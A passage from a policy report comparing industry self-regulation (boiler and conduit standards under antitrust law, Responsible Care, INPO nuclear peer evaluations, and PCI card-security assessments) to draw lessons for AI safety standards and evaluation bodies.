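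| Safeguard | The boiler letter | The conduit vote |
|---|---|---|
| Members disclose their employers | Little help, since James and Hardin were hiding their part in writing the question | Little help, since the votes would still have counted |
| Members with a stake stand aside | James would have had to, but Hardin worked for an insurer with no obvious stake | Effective if it covered everyone whose costs a company had paid |
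| Balanced voting classes | No help, because nobody voted on the first letter | Probably effective, unless recruits registered as users or distributors |
| A right of appeal | Hydrolevel complained, and the subcommittee that James chaired backed the letter | Indian Head appealed, and the board looked only for a broken rule |
| Published interpretations | Hydrolevel could have challenged the reasoning at once | No help, because the vote was no secret |
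| Weighing objections instead of counting votes, as the IETF tries to do | No help, because Hardin alone decided | Probably effective against 230 silent recruits |

No single safeguard clearly prevents both schemes. Balanced voting protects a standard while it is being written, but not later, when a single official may interpret it in reply to a routine enquiry. An AI standards body would need a balanced vote on its rules and an independent second reader for its interpretations. Its appeals panel should also be free to ask whether the process was fair even when everyone followed the rules, since the U.S. Supreme Court held that following a body's own rules does not by itself make conduct lawful.

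Lawsuits succeeded where the procedures had failed, but the Supreme Court did not rule until eleven years after the boiler letter and eight years after the conduit vote. A small AI testing firm could lose its customers in months, long before a court ruled on its case.

### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering its claimed benefits. They judge most joint standards under the more forgiving "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the gains. A safety standard does well under this test if it reflects expert judgment and the process kept companies with a stake in the result from biasing it. Joint enforcement is riskier. In the conduit case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts scrutinize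 efforts to enforce a private standard more closely than agreement on its content.

A good motive is not enough to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would face the same problem if they argued that they must agree to stop racing each other because racing is unsafe.

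Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must apply the rule of reason to standards bodies' standards work. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting that work is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. To qualify, a body must have open and balanced procedures, provide due process and appeals, and make decisions by consensus. The act does not protect the companies that take part, and it does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets. Had it existed in 1971, it might have spared ASME the triple damages that Powell complained about, but it would not have protected McDonnell & Miller. A body that three AI companies ran for themselves would probably not qualify.

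### Common tests and common delays

Most of a shared evaluation practice looks lawful on this basis. Rules on internet access, monitoring and incident reports govern how companies test, and leave each company free to decide what to sell and when. Anthropic's conditions for its outside testers carry even less legal risk, because they require no agreement with competitors. If several developers jointly refused to hire any tester that a standards body had not approved, a rejected firm would have a much stronger legal case against them.

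A joint delay is more dangerous, because an agreement that all developers will wait, say, six months looks like a limit on output. If they instead agree that each will hold back a model until it passes a common test, they can present the test as a safety standard, and a company that does the work faster can still release first.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and on public statements of agreement from leaders of the other three companies the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth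 less. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own.

Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies may jointly ask the government to act. An actual agreement would be harder to defend. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The verification that would make such a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it.

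The same analysis argues that legal uncertainty discourages even harmless cooperation on safety. Just Security reports that staff at leading developers often privately blame their companies' lawyers. The problem grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have since sought comments on replacements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation, asks for a safe harbour covering AI safety and security in its *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

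The companies' fear is probably real, but it has not stopped them from cooperating to protect their own products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models. The International Center for Law & Economics noted in its comments to the agencies that they did so while still unsure what the law let them share.

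New guidelines would reassure company lawyers about government enforcement, but they would not bind private plaintiffs, who brought the suits against ASME and Allied. Amodei's essay suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies or "at least enable" them. Firm protection from private suits would need an act of Congress. Congress could follow the 2004 law and reduce liability only for bodies with open and balanced procedures.

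## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: industry programmes after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

McDonnell & Miller and the steel companies used safety rules to protect their sales. Chemical makers and nuclear operators had a better reason to write rules together, because an accident at one company had damaged the standing of all of them. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical makers then started the Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985 and in the United States in 1988.

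Members of both programmes promised to do more than the law required. Nuclear plants became far more reliable, while chemical companies in Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. The nuclear programme had full-time evaluators, fewer members and a regulator that could close a plant. But outsiders know much less about the nuclear programme, so its success is harder to confirm than the chemical programme's failure.

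### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful company could therefore do little for its reputation by itself.

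The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989. In the late 1990s it had about 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and what suppliers and customers did with the chemicals. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of the programme by 2000.

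The codes specified what a company should organise but set no performance levels. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. They attribute some of this restraint to antitrust law. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

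In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but the reviewers did not check for breaches of regulations. When the group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

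### Free-riding on a good name

If the public comes to trust chemical makers, even those that did nothing to earn that trust benefit, which economists call free-riding. A company can free-ride without joining a trade association because, as Nash notes, non-members enjoy many of the benefits of the association's work. It can also join, use the programme's name and skip the expensive parts. This is arguably worse, because outsiders then have trouble telling careful members from careless ones.

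King and Lenox compare joining a programme but making no effort to buying insurance. After an accident, the company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Heavy polluters have the most use for this protection, so they have a strong reason to join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this "adverse selection" as one of the main threats to such programmes.

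The optimists reasonably argued that embarrassment, new habits and useful advice might improve members' conduct even if nobody was ever punished. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where a lagging company had to face its peers and could learn from them. King and Lenox investigated which side was right.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public federal database. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate.

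Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before it, while non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

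King and Lenox's evidence that members did worse is fairly weak. Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data do not capture, and may have reported their emissions more honestly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left partway through. The figures for plant size are also uncertain, because King and Lenox had to estimate staff numbers for earlier years, partly from plants' reported changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80, according to *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger.

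Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, the published version of that paper. To separate the programme's effect from the fact that dirtier companies joined it, they used characteristics of each company's other plants as "instrumental variables", meaning factors that influence whether a company joins but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, might persuade Dow to join, but it shouldn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana.

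By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of average cuts.

There is some reason to doubt the exact figure. The method assumes that the Louisiana plant gains nothing useful from what Dow does in New Jersey, but large companies do move cleaner processes between plants. The result also changed between versions. The working paper covered 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% rise. The published paper reports a 15.1% rise in pollution intensity. None of these estimates supports the claim that Responsible Care made its members noticeably cleaner than other companies, but it is still unclear whether it made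 them dirtier.

### Fewer accidents, though

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

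A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mainly affect the neighbours. As with internet standards, companies seem to have followed the advice that protected them and neglected advice that mainly protected others.

The gain in safety may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010. Perhaps the early members had already made the easy improvements, or non-members had caught up.

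### Outside certification

Terry Yosie, the association's spokesman, responded to critics in the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. In June 2002 the association approved third-party certification for Responsible Care as a whole. From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years, with the first round due by the end of 2007.

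Many researchers had asked for this reform, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues had already looked for an effect on accidents. Their published article, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, covers 1,136 plants and also reports no significant effect.

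Serious accidents are rare and pollution data are noisy, so both studies could have missed a modest benefit. Li and colleagues' 2014 draft also proposed a more hopeful theory, that certification helps where a programme is failing and does nothing where it already works. The main evidence for this was an early version of the emissions study, which had found that members cut their pollution more once certification began. The final version did not find this.

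The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors certified management practices. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce emissions, a manager in charge of it and a yearly review, even if emissions hardly change. Andrew King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need both impartial checks and an outside force, such as a threat of regulation, to discipline members. Certification provided the checks, but a company that disliked them could leave the association and keep making chemicals.

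### How INPO evaluates a plant

A nuclear operator has no comparable way out. Every company that runs or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since the start. In 2007, INPO had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million, or about $3 million per member. It had about 360 staff then and has about the same number now, including some 60 on loan from the industry. Its board consists of utility executives, so the companies it evaluates also oversee it.

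INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the evaluations, which take place about every two years:

1. INPO puts together a team of 15 to 20 people. Some are its own staff and others are peers, such as senior reactor operators from other companies. The team studies the plant's data before it arrives.
2. On site, the team follows jobs in operations, maintenance, engineering and other departments, and watches control-room crews deal with emergencies on a simulator. It measures the plant against INPO's own standards, which often go beyond the law.
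3. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. It may add impressions that are too subjective for the written report, such as a sense that managers have grown complacent.
4. INPO rates the plant from 1, which means excellent, to 5, which means that the safety margin is substantially reduced. It gives the chief executive this number privately.
5. The company commits in writing to specific repairs or changes, and the next team checks whether they worked.

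The visits are substantial. Bradshaw (2021), a union official at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York state, described 20 evaluators spending two weeks there.

INPO does not publish the ratings, but it has shown the industry's chief executives how their plants rank in a closed session at their annual meeting. Embarrassment works better here than it did in the chemical industry because a serious accident at the worst plant could hurt everyone in the room, by turning the public against nuclear power and leading regulators to restrict every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success, called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Peer reviewers can easily begin to go easy on each other, as critics said American accounting firms did, but nuclear operators have a reason to be strict because an accident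 at a dangerous plant would put their own plants at risk of restrictions.

Besides embarrassing a company, INPO can go to its board of directors if the chief executive does not respond, and as a last resort it can suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is allowed to read the evaluation reports at INPO's office, and a suspended company might have trouble getting insurance.

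The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down, stands behind INPO's programme. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO keeps its dealings with each company private but encourages plants to let NRC staff read their reports on site. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require the company to report, and the company doesn't report it, INPO must make sure somebody does. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close.

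### Peach Bottom: private warnings and a public shutdown

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to a chronology by TMIA, a campaign group, INPO evaluated the plant in December 1984, found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered a Philadelphia Electric nuclear plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The company's recovery plan focused on the plant and its operators. INPO thought the underlying problem was the company's senior management, and its president, Zack Pate, told the company so bluntly in early 1988. Within months, Philadelphia Electric's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

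Peach Bottom is the best-known example of INPO's power. Few trade bodies have helped remove the leaders of a large member company. A government inspector would have found it hard to blame a utility's top executives, since federal rules mostly concern equipment and procedures.

The timing makes INPO look less effective. It had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings evidently did not stop it. The company's leaders lost their positions only after the NRC had closed the plant and the closure was costing the company money every day. Peer pressure did not get a plant with a dangerous control room shut down, though it probably determined who left and how thorough the recovery was.

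### Davis-Besse: a well-regarded plant

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that cracked tubes had leaked boric acid onto the lid, probably for several years. The acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only an inner lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was never meant to hold the pressure. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

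NRC inspectors had seen warning signs, including acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with them, but did not realise what they meant. The agency considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" and so carried out fewer inspections. In 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they need not. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of the following March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, but then settled for an inspection by mid-February.

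INPO also missed the danger, or at least failed to stop it. Its teams visited plants about every two years, so they had probably been to Davis-Besse more than once while the hole was growing. One of INPO's main jobs is to spread the lessons of past faults, and two cases of this kind of corrosion had occurred in 1987. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the official investigation, concludes that the near-accident was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

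INPO, which calls the episode a defining moment for the industry, afterwards circulated a detailed account of the weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, with recommendations for every other plant. Its teams then checked that each plant had acted on the recommendations. This was a serious response, and much more than Responsible Care could have required of its members.

Davis-Besse also shows the danger of giving less attention to companies with good reputations, because the NRC had thought it knew which plants it could leave alone. INPO now makes a similar judgement when it sorts plants into four categories by how closely it needs to engage with them, according to a January 2026 interview with INPO executive Jeff Place (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Almost 70% of plants are in the category that needs the least engagement, and INPO wants 90% there by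 2030. This is a sensible use of evaluators' time if the data that plants send in are good.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Place told Gallier that every year since 2020 the industry has also beaten INPO's targets for reducing smaller events that can lead to serious ones.

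These are large improvements, and INPO surely deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every nuclear operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running, especially once some states opened their electricity markets to competition. A reactor that rarely breaks down is usually safer and more profitable, so plants might have improved considerably without any peer pressure.

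Most of the figures also come from INPO. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a part that INPO wrote about the industry's safety work.

### The case against secrecy

INPO's defenders argue that confidentiality makes the evaluations honest. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit a mistake to a visiting colleague if it won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and INPO's members avoid using its documents in litigation. An evaluation team can also tell a chief executive that it has a bad feeling about a plant, which it might leave out of a public report. The insurer and the NRC can see the reports, so the secrecy isn't complete.

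The objection to INPO's confidentiality is that people who live near a plant cannot judge the system meant to protect them. INPO's reports on Davis-Besse might have shown whether its teams missed the boric acid there or noticed it and failed to persuade the owner to act. The public needs to know which, since the first would call for better evaluators and the second for stronger sanctions.

The chemical industry provides the best argument for openness. Economists could show that Responsible Care had failed on pollution only because the law made every large plant publish its emissions. The association then changed the programme, partly in response to such criticism. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. Outsiders would have found it much harder to notice if INPO's evaluations had slowly become less effective.

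Candid conversations probably do need to stay confidential, but an overall rating is less sensitive. Bradshaw told union members in a notice on a public website that Nine Mile Point was rated "2", and there is no obvious reason this would have made anyone at the plant less frank. But publishing every rating would give companies a reason to fight over each number and might make teams reluctant to give bad ones. INPO could reasonably keep the details private, publish the ratings after some years, and let independent researchers test whether low ratings predict trouble.

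### Which differences mattered

The two programmes differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 160 of about 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's data | Every operator, 27 companies in 2007 |
| What members had to achieve | Management practices, with no set level of emissions | Standards of plant performance, often above the legal minimum |
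| Who checked | The company itself, with limited peer review from 1996 | Full-time staff and visiting peers |
| What the public could see | Each plant's emissions, under a separate federal law | The NRC's findings, but not INPO's reports |
| Final sanction | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Suspension, which INPO had never used by 2007 |
| What would follow from it | Loss of the trade association's services and its name | Trouble with insurance, and probably attention from the NRC |

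Neither body had used its final sanction, so the number of punishments cannot explain the different results. The consequences a punished member would have faced probably explain them. An expelled chemical company would have joined more than a thousand others that were doing business well outside the programme, while a suspended nuclear operator would have been the only one in the country outside its industry's programme.

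The small number of nuclear operators also helped, because a few dozen chief executives can know one another and remember who came last. A chemical company could fall short for years without most other members noticing. Shared reputation mattered in both industries but was evidently not enough, since Bhopal had hurt chemical makers everywhere and many still did not do the work their programme required. The certification studies suggest that outside checks are not enough either if a certificate concerns paperwork and losing it has few consequences.

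Frontier AI developers are few, as nuclear operators are, and the public may well blame all of them for one company's accident. But they compete much harder. When INPO began, most utilities were monopolies in their own territories, so an operator could tell the others about its mistakes without losing customers to them. INPO lacks that advantage with the new companies that are designing reactors and competing for investors. Place told Gallier that some of them will not talk to INPO until they have non-disclosure agreements, which it is now negotiating. INPO has had little contact with others, many of them developers of very small reactors, even though an accident at one of these reactors would hurt the whole industry.

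## Payment card security: enforcement by contract

Card brands such as Visa and Mastercard have used their power to cut merchants off to make them protect card numbers. A shop that can no longer take these cards may lose most of its customers, whereas an expelled chemical company could carry on making chemicals. No US federal law requires merchants in general to follow the brands' security standard. Merchants follow it because their contracts with their banks require it, and a breach can cost them a great deal of money. The checks have been weaker than the penalties, partly because each merchant chooses and pays the person who checks it.

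### From rival programmes to one standard

Visa published its first security rules for online merchants in October 1999, according to a history by the payment company PayJunction. Other brands started their own programmes, so a merchant that took several kinds of card had to follow several sets of rules. In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard agreed on common requirements, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). On 7 September 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council with American Express, Discover and the Japanese brand JCB to maintain the standard (PCI Security Standards Council, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006).

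The council owns the standard, but each brand enforces it separately. Visa's *Security Standards* page states that Visa still manages all enforcement for its own cards. Whatever the brands' reasons, separate enforcement carries less antitrust risk than joint enforcement would.

The standard has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over the internet, logging who has access to them and testing security regularly. Under version 3.2.1, which applied until March 2024, these broke down into 252 detailed requirements and 417 test procedures. Version 4 came out in March 2022, and merchants had until 31 March 2025 to meet the last of its 64 new requirements. It made three notable changes:

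- A company may meet a requirement's objective in its own way if it can show that its method works.
- Companies must produce more evidence that their controls work all year, and not only when the assessor visits.
- Online merchants must list and authorise the scripts that run on their payment pages, because criminals had begun to tamper with these scripts and copy card numbers as customers typed them.

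### How a rule reaches a shop

1. The card brand sets security rules for every bank that handles card payments on behalf of merchants. The industry calls these banks acquirers.
2. The acquirer puts the same duties into its contracts with merchants and with processors, the companies that pass transactions between shops and banks.
3. A large merchant hires an assessor from the council's list of approved firms. The assessor examines the merchant's systems and writes a report on compliance, which the merchant gives to its acquirer.
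4. If criminals steal card numbers, the brand can fine the acquirer, which recovers the money from the merchant or processor under their contract. The brand can also insist on stricter assessments or, in the extreme, refuse to carry the company's payments.

Only larger merchants need a full assessment, in which an outsider inspects a sample of systems, reads documents and interviews staff. The FTC (2016) gave the threshold as more than 1 million card transactions a year, though each card brand has its own detailed rules. Smaller merchants usually fill in and sign a self-assessment questionnaire, so the bank relies almost entirely on what the merchant reports.

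### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States. In April 2008 Trustwave, the dominant assessor, found it compliant. Thieves began taking its card data about two months later, according to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014). Heartland announced the breach on 20 January 2009. The usual estimate is 130 million cards, but a court document cited in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems* gives that figure for Heartland and the supermarket chain Hannaford combined.

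In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, put it on probation with closer monitoring, and announced fines against the banks that sponsored it (*Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay*, 2009). But Heartland kept processing Visa payments. Visa's strongest sanction, cutting Heartland off, was probably never realistic because it would have hurt all the shops that used such a large processor.

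The costs of the breach did pass down the chain to Heartland. In January 2010 it agreed to a settlement of up to $60 million for the banks that had issued the Visa cards. Heartland was to fund up to $59.22 million of that, and the deal also settled claims between Heartland and its sponsoring banks, according to ATM Marketplace's *Heartland, Visa reach $60 million settlement* (2010). Digital Transactions reported further settlements of $41.4 million with Mastercard and $3.54 million with American Express. By May 2010 Heartland had recorded $139.4 million in costs from the breach, including more than $26 million in legal fees.

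Trustwave also passed the retailer Target at the end of September 2013. Between 27 November and 18 December, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and 70 million records of personal information from Target's network. Replacing the cards alone cost card issuers more than $200 million, according to *Breaking the Target* (2017). Target later agreed to pay Visa card issuers up to $67 million, and paid $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia.

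Days after the theft, Target hired Verizon, which both investigates breaches and assesses merchants, to look for weaknesses. According to Verizon's confidential report, which KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained, nothing stopped an intruder inside Target's network from reaching every cash register in every store.

An assessor can leave out systems that are properly separated from card data, which makes the assessment much cheaper. If the separation is faulty, the assessor never examines part of the route a thief could take. Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, told the Star Tribune that Trustwave had made a more basic mistake and overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. Carr had an obvious motive for blaming the assessor, but he conceded that a proper assessment would not have prevented the theft.

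### Assessors whom the merchant pays

A merchant that finds its assessor too strict can hire another one the next year, much as a company can change its auditor. In 2016, merchants in the United States could choose from 193 approved assessor firms, according to JD Supra.

A former Trustwave assessor told the Star Tribune he had completed about one assessment a week and had often seen errors. He said an assessor on a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by completing as many assessments as possible. Others in the industry said Trustwave sold assessments cheaply in the hope of selling more profitable security services afterwards. Careless assessors risked little because most of their contracts limited their liability. Two banks sued Trustwave and Target in March 2014 but dropped the case within days, as eWeek's *Banks Drop Class-Action Suit Against Target, Trustwave*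 (2014) reported.

The newspaper found at least six Trustwave clients besides Target that had suffered a breach after a clean report. One was the processor RBS WorldPay, which Trustwave passed in July 2008. About three months later, a gang used the processor's systems to take more than $9.4 million from cash machines in 12 hours. But Trustwave had carried out thousands of assessments, and the biggest assessor will tend to have the most breached clients even if its work is average. A fair comparison would need the breach rate among each assessor's clients, which outsiders could not work out because Visa and Mastercard kept secret which assessor had checked which merchant.

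In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessors, including Verizon and PricewaterhouseCoopers but not Trustwave, to explain how they worked. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FTC launches study of assessment process for payment card industry data security* (2016), the FTC asked how many clients each firm had found non-compliant, how many had suffered a breach within a year of an assessment, and whether clients had a say in drafting the reports. It also asked for examples of the assessor letting a client fix problems before certifying it. The FTC does not appear to have published the answers.

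### The claim that no breached company was compliant

Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated were fully compliant when they were breached, according to Information Security Buzz. Target expected the same finding about itself, and warned in government filings that investigators almost always find a breached company non-compliant.

This finding is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators would probably have found much the same if the standard had done nothing. Full compliance means meeting every applicable requirement at once. If a company had a 99% chance of meeting each of the 252 detailed requirements, and these chances were independent, it would meet all of them only about 8% of the time. A determined investigator could therefore find a gap at most companies, including those that never had a breach.

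The investigator also knows that a theft happened and can often see how the thieves got in, while the assessor had to guess where to look. A successful theft is evidence of non-compliance with some requirements. For example, if thieves copied card numbers for weeks before anyone noticed, the company's monitoring evidently failed. It is therefore unsurprising that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed breach had met the requirement to track and monitor access, according to a Verizon figure quoted by eWeek.

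A finding of non-compliance also suits the standard's supporters. The council can blame the merchant instead of its own rules, and the assessor can say, sometimes correctly, that the merchant let its security lapse after the visit. But if every breach cancels the certificate retroactively, a breach can never count as evidence that the certificate was wrong.

A better test would record which companies were compliant before anyone knew of a breach, then compare breach rates between those that passed and those that failed. Verizon came closer when it reported that breached organisations had lower compliance with 10 of the 12 main requirements. That is some evidence that the controls help, but the two groups are hard to compare because an investigation after a theft is more thorough than a routine assessment.

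### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon also collects draft reports from interim assessments, which take place several months before the yearly one that counts. Nearly all the companies in its sample had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures mostly measure whether they stayed compliant. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives these results:

| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
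|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The first column falls sharply, but the second shows that the average company was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2015, so many of the companies that fell short probably did so on a few items. Verizon blames part of the 2023 drop on the work of moving to version 4.

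The sample is also weak. The latest data came from six assessor firms, including Verizon, which doesn't know what share of the world's assessments they cover. In 2018 Verizon was adding about 400 reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The percentages for the 12 main requirements all fit samples of just 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023. If those were the samples, the share of fully compliant organisations fell from 11 in 34 to 9 in 63. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so discouraging figures could help its business.

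Even so, the series is reasonable evidence that a company can pass its yearly assessment and then fall out of compliance. Companies did worst on the requirement to test their own security, which fewer than half fully met in 2023. A yearly certificate would probably be even less useful for AI evaluations, because testers can change the network and the task from one run to the next.

### Laws that borrow the standard

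Three states put parts of the brands' rules into law. In 2007, Minnesota barred merchants from keeping certain card data after a sale and made merchants that kept it pay banks' costs from any later breach. Banks sued Target under this law, and in September 2015 a federal judge let them sue as a class, according to Hunton's *Target data breach litigation district court certifies class of financial institutions*. Nevada went further in 2009 and required merchants that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. The card brands' council can therefore change what Nevada law requires by publishing a new version.

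Washington's 2010 law makes large merchants and processors liable for the cost of replacing cards if their carelessness leads to a breach. It exempts a company that passed a PCI DSS assessment in the previous year, and nobody can revoke the assessment afterwards for this purpose. The exemption is fair to a merchant that trusted its assessor, but it also gives merchants a good reason to prefer a lenient assessor.

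The FTC has been inconsistent about what a certificate proves. In a settlement with the hotel company Wyndham, it accepted PCI DSS certification as sufficient evidence of reasonable security for card data. But in 2015 it reached a $100 million settlement with LifeLock, an identity-protection company that had been certified, over allegations that included poor data security. Ropes & Gray recount that one commissioner cited the Wyndham settlement in dissent. Three others answered that certifications alone "will not suffice".

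### Making the merchant pay for fraud

In 2015 the card brands tried another way to influence merchants, one that required no assessor. A magnetic stripe gives the card reader the same data every time, so a thief who copies that data can make a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless.

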